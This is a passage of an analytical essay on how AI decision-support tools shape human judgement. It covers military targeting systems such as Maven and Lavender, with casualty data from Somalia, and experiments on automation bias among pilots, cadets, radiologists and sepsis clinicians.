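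*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for the casualty monitor Airwars, reports that Maven's computer vision detected the vehicle after human observers had missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Its source is *Project Maven*, a book published this year by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

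The software correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not show that the men inside were labourers with coffee and pumpkin seeds, and nobody else at the scene seems to have known either. If Manson's account is correct, Maven was one of the causes of the attack, because without it the Americans might never have noticed the three men. If the vehicle had held armed fighters on their way to the compound, the same detection might have saved soldiers' lives. The detection could not establish whether the unidentified vehicle was a threat, so the commander still had to decide that himself.

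### Lavender and the Gospel

The site at Minab was already mislabeled in the database when it entered the system. Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to be militants, could itself mislabel people.

Most public information about Lavender, an AI system the Israeli army used to identify targets in Gaza, comes from an April 2024 article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The army approved use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. Officers then spent as little as 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of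 the 37,000 people were wrongly marked.

The officers said such errors arose because Lavender flagged people whose communications resembled those of known militants, which could include police officers, civil-defence workers and militants' relatives. It could also flag someone who had the same name as a militant or had acquired a militant's old phone. A neighbour could easily have cleared up many of these cases, but an officer with 20 seconds to check had little chance of discovering them.

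They also described a crude way of estimating how many people would die with the target. Software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that was thought to have fled. A house where ten people had lived counted as holding five if half the neighbourhood was thought to have gone, even if all ten were still there. Several hours could pass between the alert that a man had gone home and the strike on his house, and one officer recalled attacks in which the target was not there. Somebody could have counted the people in the house or checked again that the man was inside, but this would have taken time for every target.

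The Israeli military denies much of this. It said in 2024 that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the requirements of international law. The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University. In that talk, an officer from Israel's signals-intelligence unit described using machine learning to find unknown members of Hamas by their similarity to known ones, though he also said that people made the decisions.

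The Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, is less disputed. The military has publicly described it as a tool for producing targets quickly, and says that an analyst reviews its recommendations. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that it generated 100 targets a day during the fighting of 2021, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza. In an earlier article, from November 2023, Abraham's sources said that the target files stated how many civilians an attack was likely to kill. If they were right, commanders had that estimate and attacked anyway, so better data would not have stopped them.

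These accounts come from a few anonymous officers, and the army has not released error rates or records that would confirm or refute them. They also mix the software's mistakes with the army's policies. According to Abraham's sources, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant in the early weeks of the war. Staff could have applied the same limit to a handwritten list of targets, though compiling 37,000 names by hand would have been difficult. If these accounts are accurate, Lavender caused some errors, and the army chose a procedure too quick to catch them.

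### Somalia before and after Maven

Individual cases cannot show whether AI has made wrongful strikes more or less common. Shabibi instead tried to compare whole periods in Somalia, where, according to Manson, the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars keeps a database of known US air and ground actions there since 2007. The Intercept (2020) explains that the database draws on statements by US Africa Command, news reports, social-media posts, photographs, videos, and military documents that journalists obtained under freedom-of-information law.

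Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, from which the deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

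The rise in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, because 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier average per strike. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven could have contributed to both increases, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks on them.

However, the rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The looser rules covered all of the two years after Maven but less than half of the two years before it.

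Amnesty International's counts suggest that the new rules mattered more than Maven, at least at first. Mail & Guardian's *US war in Somalia kills civilians* (2019) reports Amnesty's counts as 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. Amnesty dates 34 of the 2017 strikes to the nine months after Trump's decision, a rate of nearly four a month. The rate was about the same in 2018, the first full year with Maven. Airwars counts more strikes and its second period runs to the end of 2019, so Amnesty's figures do not rule out a later effect from Maven.

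The casualty figures are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars considers the reporting fair. The minimums for the two periods in Shabibi's comparison add up to 104, more than Airwars' minimum of 91, so the comparison presumably uses a broader or more recent count. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths. Better local reporting after 2017 could also have made strikes look deadlier than before, even if they were not.

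Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that AI's role in civilian harm is almost impossible to establish. The article also finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The lack of evidence is a fair reply to that claim, but the same gaps in the data would make a benefit hard to detect. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on drone footage from there.

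A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes carried out without it, under the same rules and in the same months. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and its own staff may not always know. In February 2024 an American strike in al-Qaim, Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. American forces carried out 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that night. Press.lv's Russian-language report *Проект Maven* reports that a military official said Maven had helped choose targets for the operation. The military acknowledged that it had probably killed al-Rawi, but said it could not tell whether anyone had used AI for that strike.

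## How a system's output narrows the judgement of the person using it

Military records rarely show what an officer would have decided without the software. Experiments can show this more directly, because researchers can give a system's advice to some people, withhold it from others and compare their decisions. The results are relevant to the argument's third premise, that people who use an output to make a decision often cannot restore the context missing from it.

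Researchers usually call this problem automation bias, a term that describes people's mistakes without explaining them. The mistakes could have at least four causes. The user may see the recommendation before she has looked for options of her own. She may not know which facts the system has already taken into account. She may no longer do the work through which people used to learn about a case. Finally, she may have too many cases to look into any of them properly.

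### When the suggestion comes first

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to route flights around bad weather using a planning program. Ten of them, chosen at random, had to draw every route point by point, while the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The last ten had the same options, but the computer also showed them a route free of forecast turbulence and rain as soon as it detected a problem.

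The program treated the weather forecast as certain. An experienced pilot knows that a storm may drift or grow, and may want to keep further away from it than the forecast requires.

On a flight from Portland, Oregon, to the Chicago area, all 30 pilots went north of a line of storms. Nearly all of those who could get a route from the computer accepted it, often after looking only at the national map. Most of those who drew their own routes stayed further from the storms. Choosing waypoints one at a time made them zoom in on a place where the direct route passed close to the forecast storm, which led them to ask whether the storm might move. Both routes were reasonable. The researchers admit that they also missed this uncertainty when they designed the test.

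On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's first suggestion was poor because it ran between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose that route. The pilots who drew every route themselves never saw the computer's suggestion, so any who chose the same route had found it on their own.

| | Drew every route | Could ask for a route | Saw a route at once |
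|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago flight: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Chicago flight: worked out more than one route | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| San Antonio flight: chose the poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| San Antonio flight: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

The Chicago figures could be explained by people no longer looking once they have a suggestion, but the San Antonio figures can't, because the pilots who saw a route at once explored more than anyone else. Several of them worked out a western route, noticed moderate turbulence on the last third of it and rejected it. They then returned to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. These pilots apparently treated the suggestion as their default and judged the alternative more strictly.

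Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an account of the same experiment, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route (four pilots against one). If the design had made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still have appeared about three times in ten, so the San Antonio result is weak evidence on its own. The difference in the routes chosen on the Chicago flight would have arisen by chance less than once in 250 times.

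Pilots without suggestions made other mistakes. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, four of the ten who drew their own routes went south of the storms into a headwind, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel. Three pilots in this group had never opened the wind map. The program accounted for wind, and 19 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from it went north. It therefore helped pilots allow for wind, but it seems to have made them less attentive to a factor it left out.

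A first suggestion probably does the most harm when there are many possible options and the user has not yet formed a view. On a fourth flight, there were few sensible ways around a single storm, and the three groups chose much the same routes. A suggestion also does harm only if the model leaves out something that matters, as this one left out the chance that a forecast was wrong.

### Counting a fact twice or not at all

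Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 ice creams tomorrow. The manager knows that a festival is coming to town and expects it to add 60 sales. The algorithm has no record of the festival, but it is better than she is at forecasting an ordinary day, for which she would have guessed 80. She should add her 60 to the algorithm's 100, making 160.

Many people instead average the algorithm's forecast with their own. Let A be the algorithm's forecast, M the manager's guess for an ordinary day, F the effect of the festival and w the weight she gives the algorithm. Her final forecast is then:

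w × A + (1 − w) × (M + F)

With equal weights, the result is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (80 + 60), or 120, which includes only half of the 60 she added for the festival. On an ordinary day she has nothing to add and should accept the algorithm's 100, but the same rule gives her 90. She therefore relies on the algorithm too much when she has information it lacks, and too little otherwise.

In an online experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, 2025) asked people to forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to give the algorithm a fixed weight, however useful their private information was, and this raised their forecasting error by 20 to 61 per cent. The result probably applies better to scores and quantities, which a person can adjust up or down, than to the approval of a target, which is a yes-or-no decision.

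Averaging is also more reasonable when the user does not know which facts the algorithm has used. The manager who adds 60 for the festival counts it twice if the forecast already includes it, but leaves it out if she wrongly assumes that the forecast includes it. Averaging is a compromise between these mistakes. This may explain part of what Balakrishnan and colleagues saw, because people made better forecasts once they knew which facts the algorithm used. The child-abuse hotline staff who were unsure what information their model had faced the same difficulty. Radiologists have made a related mistake by treating a program's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

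Military planners may credit a system with calculations it never made. In *Fighting with Data*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) discusses Donovan, a planning assistant that Scale AI built on language models. According to Pfaff, Donovan cannot calculate the effects of terrain or how fast units move, so its answers about them are guesses. A planner who reads that a battalion will reach a river in six hours may think the figure allows for a steep road. If she knew it did not, she could add the time herself.

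People can use private information well when they can easily see what the system lacks. In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) had people estimate house prices with help from an algorithm that used recorded features of each house. Some participants also saw a photograph, which the algorithm did not have. They used it to adjust the algorithm's estimates, and the results were more accurate than those of either the people or the algorithm alone. According to the critics' third premise, people often cannot achieve this.

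The two experiments are compatible, because someone who uses half of what she knows will still do better than someone who knows nothing extra, though not as well as she could. The photograph was also unusually easy to use, since it was in front of the participants and plainly relevant to the price. An officer, by contrast, may have to remember a conversation from last month and realise that it concerns the building on his screen. The errors should be largest where users cannot see the system's inputs, and where they have valuable private information about some cases and none about others.

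### What staff learn by assembling the picture

Pfaff watched the XVIII Airborne Corps experiment with AI-enabled targeting over four years. He says that in the older process, staff went through sensor data by hand, and separate sections compared their findings in repeated briefings. Software now does more of the sorting and matching, so staff spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it. He warns that people who hand over this work may no longer understand how a conclusion was reached. They may then fail to notice when an output does not fit the context or the commander's intent.

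In the well-known comparison between the corps' 20 people and the 2,000 of the Iraq war, the 2,000 worked in a separate cell for urgent targets, so the difference is not a cut in the corps' own staff. The comparison suggests how much labour the software can save, but not what the larger staff learned from doing the work or whether any of it changed a decision.

Pfaff does not measure the loss either, and he calls his picture of the older process "an intentional straw man". The flight-planning experiment offers some of the missing evidence. Pilots who drew their own routes thought about errors in the forecast without being told to, because choosing the next waypoint made them look closely at the storm. Similarly, an analyst who reads a month of reports to build a target file may notice, without being asked to check, that one informant accuses only members of a rival family.

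Not all such work teaches people anything useful. An analyst who copies coordinates from one database to another learns little about the target and may introduce typing errors. People who are closely involved can still be wrong, as were the analysts who followed Zemari Ahmadi's car around Kabul and built up their own picture of him. Organisations should expect to lose skills when a system takes over work that exposes people to details its output leaves out. This loss may take years to appear, because the first people to use a system learned to do the work without it. Pfaff adds that such skills may be hard to regain once they have decayed.

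### More cases in the same hours

A user may know exactly what an output lacks and still have no time to find it. For example, an officer might work for eight hours (480 minutes) and have to review every target the staff proposes. She would spend any remaining time looking for context outside the file, for instance by calling a liaison officer who knows the town. Each check would take 20 minutes.

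| | Targets | Review time per target | Minutes left over | Checks for context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 60 | 5 minutes | 180 | 9 |
| Software finds more targets | 90 | 5 minutes | 30 | 1 |
| Software speeds up the review | 60 | 2 minutes | 360 | 18 |
| Software speeds up the review and the commander asks for more targets | 225 | 2 minutes | 30 | 1 |

If the number of targets rises by half, the officer has time for only one check instead of nine, because the routine reviews leave her almost no spare time. But she can make twice as many checks as before if the software shortens each review and the number of targets stays the same. The effect on her judgement depends on whether the commander uses the time saved to examine each target more closely or to attack more targets.

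Commanders have reasons to choose more targets. Pfaff points out that an enemy who appears unexpectedly may move out of range or find cover while a staff coordinates its response, so checking for context can make an army miss its chance to strike. This is a weaker excuse for haste when the target is a fixed site, such as the one in Minab.

*What is Human in Judgment?* disputes the best-known example of this pressure. Citing the Washington Post, it argues that early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to decide on Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence commanders required under Israel's rules of engagement. On either account, officers were following procedures that the army had chosen. The paper also observes that procedures may call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. An officer with no automation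 bias could then still approve bad targets by following them.

### Experiments with invented aircraft

The most direct tests of automation bias in a military task are two linked experiments. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's by checking the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail.

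After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant identified ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

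People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents correctly answered both quiz questions about AI, so the study probably included few experts.

In 2025 *What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the task with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main test used the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, about 18 per cent of the public group and 8 per cent of the cadets switched to it, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

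The cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they knew about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The public changed theirs in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

Training may explain some of this gap, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. The gap remains after a statistical adjustment that included practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Timing may also matter, because the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

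The paper also reports "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds for both groups. It counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. That figure therefore seems to include people who kept a correct answer because the AI agreed with them, which makes it poor evidence of distrust.

These experiments test whether people will accept an adviser's answer over what they see themselves, but not whether they would look for missing context, because there was none to find. In the easier rounds, everything the participants needed was in the picture, and nobody had any private information. Participants also gave an answer before hearing the advice, whereas a Maven user sees the yellow box first. An invented task cannot reproduce the fear of leaving an enemy launcher in place or of killing civilians, and in a real headquarters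 a lawyer or a senior officer may object.

The advice in the experiments was also wrong much more often than a useful tool's would be, so the experiments may understate the danger. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which the paper cites, found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Users who have seen a system succeed hundreds of times have less reason to check it, so they may be least prepared for the rare case in which missing context matters.

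### How the systems can widen judgement

Defenders of the systems can reply that a hurried staff may consider very few options without them. A 2023 US Army handbook on military decision-making says that commanders who have extremely little time can direct the staff to develop a single course of action, which commanders often choose by intuition. The fire commanders in Gary Klein's study seldom compared options at all. A system that shows a hurried commander three workable plans may therefore give him two more than he would otherwise have had. The handbook also warns that commanders start to leave out important guidance as they tire during an operation, and software could remind them of what they have omitted.

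Pfaff describes how a system's output might prompt a search for context. He imagines a model that flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley because they are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Without the model, the staff might have dismissed the formation as noise. Instead, they suspect a feint, or a screen for something valuable such as air defences. They have the software look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation, and they keep collecting new sensor data as the model revises its analysis.

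He borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as the type of a vehicle, has a right answer that more data and computing power can help find. A mystery, such as what the enemy intends, may remain open however much data the staff collects. If software takes over more of the puzzles, officers have more attention for the mysteries, where their knowledge of a place or an opponent is most useful. One pilot in the flight-planning experiment said "It's like delegating responsibility," and liked the program for much the same reason.

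People can also make mistakes by ignoring a system's output. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on its own mistaken judgement instead.

These examples show that systems can widen judgement, but not how often they do. Pfaff's valley is imaginary, and the Army handbook does not compare the options that commanders consider with and without such software. The San Antonio flight is a more direct test. Of the ten pilots who were shown a suggestion immediately, nine explored more than one direction, but four still chose the poor route. A system is more likely to help if the staff would otherwise have considered only one plan and the alternatives differ in more than detail.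 The staff also needs enough time to examine the plan the system recommends as critically as the others.

A system may also propose a plan that no officer would have thought of. Pfaff gives the example of the Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War, when Ulysses Grant left his supply lines behind and manoeuvred between two enemy forces. The plan went against accepted military principles and his subordinate William Sherman did not see its promise, but the city fell. If software had recommended it, a staff would have had little experience to judge it by and might not have been able to tell a brilliant idea from an error in the model. Officers who accept only the suggestions that match their experience will gain few new options, but accepting others means relying on a system whose omissions they may not be able to see.

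## Evidence from medicine

In hospitals, researchers can often establish exactly what information a system leaves out, then give it to some doctors but not others and compare their diagnoses. Radiology offers the most systems to study. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

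### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

A radiologist may not be able to tell from a chest X-ray whether a cloudy patch is fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. A program that analyses only the X-ray cannot take the cough into account.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, last revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues measured the value of contextual information. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 real patients and estimate the chance that each patient had various conditions. The radiologists worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs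 and laboratory results.

Most of the radiologists read X-rays from a new set of 15 patients under each of the four arrangements. A smaller group read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four, in sessions at least two weeks apart so they would forget their earlier answers. A third group read 50 X-rays without the AI and then with it.

The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that learned from 224,316 X-rays without clinical histories. Its developers left the histories out because American privacy rules require somebody to check such notes by hand before release. The hospital still had this context, and a newer model that can read text could use it if the hospital supplied it.

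Few chest conditions have a definitive test, so the researchers compared each estimate with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The average difference was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing the clinical history reduced this difference by 4 per cent. Seeing the AI's predictions had no significant effect on it on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, as their estimates moved 18 per cent closer to them.

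Patient history helped radiologists about as much with the AI as without it. This counts against one version of the critics' third premise, because the AI's prediction did not noticeably stop radiologists from using context that the AI lacked. The AI also outperformed most of the radiologists even though it had only the image, which counts against the view that missing context makes a system worse than a person.

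The 4 per cent may be too high, because the five experts had read the same histories, and a radiologist who also read them might agree with the experts partly for that reason, whether or not the histories were a good guide to the illness. But some referring doctors had written little more than the main symptom, and fuller histories might have helped more, so the figure may instead be too low.

### Counting the same shadow twice

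The AI improved radiologists' estimates when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent. It made them worse when its prediction was uncertain or when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have benefited from the AI on average, because they could disregard predictions that added no information.

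Agarwal and colleagues tested several explanations of how the radiologists revised their estimates. In the explanation that fitted best, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

A hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have pneumonia, illustrates why the second error matters. A radiologist can see whether the X-ray shows a shadow. A program can also measure whether the shadow has a sharp or blurred edge, which she cannot judge by eye.

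| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total | Chance of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow with a sharp edge | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Shadow with a blurred edge | 120 | 100 | 220 | 55% |
| No shadow | 40 | 640 | 680 | 6% |
| All patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

A radiologist sees a shadow on a patient's scan. Of the 320 patients with such a shadow, 160 have pneumonia, so she estimates a 50 per cent chance that this patient has it. A decision-support program also detects a sharp edge and estimates a 40 per cent chance. She should lower her estimate to 40 per cent, because the program's estimate already takes the shadow into account.

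Suppose she instead treats the program's figure as separate evidence. The program gives a figure of 40 per cent to 40 of the 200 patients with pneumonia (20 per cent) and 60 of the 800 without it (7.5 per cent), so this figure is about 2.7 times as common among patients with pneumonia. She multiplies her even odds by 2.7, which raises her estimate from 50 to 73 per cent. Her estimate should have fallen, but it rose because she counted the shadow twice.

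Giving the AI too little weight makes this mistake smaller. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists' weight on the AI's evidence was 0.26, where 1 would have been correct. With that weight, the radiologist in the example would still move in the wrong direction, from 50 to about 56 per cent. The real radiologists made the same kind of error when the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 per cent. These predictions raised their estimates on average, although a correct combination would have lowered them.

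The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray. The researchers had told them, shown them 50 examples of its output and checked that they understood the instructions. In the sales-forecasting experiment, people did better once they knew which facts the algorithm used, but that knowledge was evidently not enough for the radiologists. Users also have to work out how much the system's evidence overlaps with their own, which is much harder when both come from an image than when the system lacks a fact, such as whether there is a festival.

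The researchers then calculated who should read each X-ray. For radiologists who make these errors, it was usually best to leave the case to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen the AI's prediction. If a missed diagnosis was serious enough, radiologists would read about half the cases, mostly without the AI. If they combined the evidence correctly, they would read many more cases with the AI's help.

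A later experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found that they gave the advice too little weight. The errors vary between people. With the AI, 48 per cent of the radiologists did better, but neither experience nor accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found larger gains among people who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

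In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an approved tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the tool flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12 per cent. They may have learned that the tool deserved more trust, or stopped checking it so carefully.

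Patients' death rates did not change, even though the average radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled. That is reassuring, but many missed clots would not kill the patient, so they would not show up in death rates. Some radiologists rejected half of the tool's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all. Unless their patients differed greatly, some radiologists must have trusted the tool too much or too little.

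### Testing whether doctors know something extra

Radiologists usually work from pictures and notes, but an emergency doctor meets the patient. *Auditing for Human Expertise* sets out a way to test whether such a doctor's decisions draw on information that is absent from the recorded data:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded data are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the mistakes in the doctors' actual decisions.
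3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two patients' decisions. Then count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, starting from the actual decisions each time.
5. Check how often the shuffled decisions contain as few mistakes as the actual ones.

Suppose two patients have the same record. The doctor admits one, who later needs urgent treatment, and sends the other home, where he recovers. Swapping the decisions would turn two correct ones into two mistakes. If doctors relied only on the record, their choice between such patients would be luck, and a swap would be as likely to remove mistakes as to add them. If the actual decisions contain fewer mistakes than nearly all random reshufflings among patients with the same record, the doctors probably knew something the record left out.

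The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The doctors had to decide whom to admit. Hospitals already had a simple points score for this, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine pieces of information such as pulse, blood pressure and whether the patient has fainted. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. The hospital's records may not include this information, but a doctor can ask the patient.

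The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42 per cent of patients met at least one of these criteria, but the doctors admitted 86 per cent. Their decisions were right for 55 per cent of patients. A rule to admit everyone who scored above 2 would have been right for 66 per cent. Compared with the doctors' decisions, the rule would have avoided about 110 needless admissions per 1,000 patients but sent home about eight more people who needed care. A doctor might reasonably think the extra admissions worthwhile.

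In the main version of the test, the researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data. Swapping the decisions within a pair can change the number of mistakes only if the two patients had different outcomes and the doctors made different decisions about them. Of the 44 pairs where this was true, swapping would have added mistakes in 42 and removed them in two. None of the 1,000 shuffled sets of decisions had as few mistakes as the real set.

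This is strong evidence that the doctors used something beyond the nine facts, even though a simple rule was more accurate than they were. But the extra information made a visible difference in only a few pairs, partly because the doctors admitted almost everyone. That information may also have been in the hospital's records. For example, the score ignores age, which a better algorithm could include.

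A doctor's decision can also affect the outcome used to judge it, much as intensive care made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data. After a patient is admitted, specialists may treat bleeding that would have stopped by itself at home, which makes the admission look correct. In these hospitals, the emergency doctor decides on admission and a specialist usually decides on treatment, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

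### What sepsis tools miss at the bedside

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, fluids through a drip, and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They often disagree about how much fluid to give and when to start vasopressors. Researchers have built a model called the AI Clinician to recommend doses of both. It sorts patients into 750 types by their vital signs and test results, then picks whichever of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses it estimates will save the most lives among patients of that type.

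Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the model with data on 18,143 patients. They then asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to treat four patients from hospital records while thinking aloud. The clinicians treated the first without the AI and the other three with its advice. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what doctors usually did.

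Eleven of the clinicians said they would want to examine the patient before deciding, which would have given them information the model did not have. Some would have raised the patient's legs, which sends blood towards the heart and indicates whether more fluid would help. Others would have used an ultrasound scanner at the bedside. Several mentioned the patient's general appearance, or as one of them put it, "How ill do they look?"

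The clinicians used the advice in four ways:

| | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 7 | Kept to their own plan every time |
| Negotiated with it | 12 | Took up some parts of the advice, such as the drug but not the dose, or postponed them |
| Considered it | 3 | Followed it completely when unsure, and otherwise rejected it |
| Trusted it | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

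A doctor who negotiates can use the advice while still applying her own knowledge. One doctor agreed with the model that a patient needed fluid and used its recommended amount, which he found hard to judge himself. Another gave the fluid first and planned to start the recommended drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond, by which time she would have information that had not been available to her or the model at the start.

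The study doesn't show that bedside knowledge would have improved the decisions. The clinicians saw only numbers and short descriptions and couldn't examine the patient, and nobody knew which treatment was best. They also rejected advice for reasons unrelated to the patient. Several considered it useless when it differed from what they usually did. A doctor who says she would learn more at the bedside may be right, but saying so is also an easy way to defend her authority.

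A larger study by members of the same group, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), tested how doctors handle bad advice. The researchers first checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients. The recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but much less reliable in complex cases, where patients had other illnesses or conflicting test results.

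The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians six complex cases with advice from this system. Those who received a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, whereas always following the advice would have led them to it only 31.8 per cent of the time. Physicians who received a less prescriptive kind of advice chose it 42.9 per cent of the time. A plain recommendation therefore doesn't always narrow judgement in the way it seemed to for some pilots in the flight-planning experiment. But doing better than bad advice doesn't show that the physicians did better with the system than they would have done alone.

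Researchers have also tried to recreate bedside conditions in experiments. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, an AI recommender and an experimenter playing the nurse. This setup lets doctors look for more information, but a mannequin can show only the signs its operators thought to include.

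Other sepsis tools warn staff that a patient may have the condition, but often lack simpler context about what the doctor has already done. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports a survey of 80 doctors in training. Of the 67 who found the alerts or the accompanying treatment advice unhelpful, three-quarters said the tools often reacted to patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and more than two-thirds said they had already ordered the right treatment when the alert appeared. Doctors interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* also dismissed alerts about patients whom staff were already checking for sepsis. Designers could fix much of this, because treatment orders are in the hospital's own computers.

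### Recording a nurse's worry

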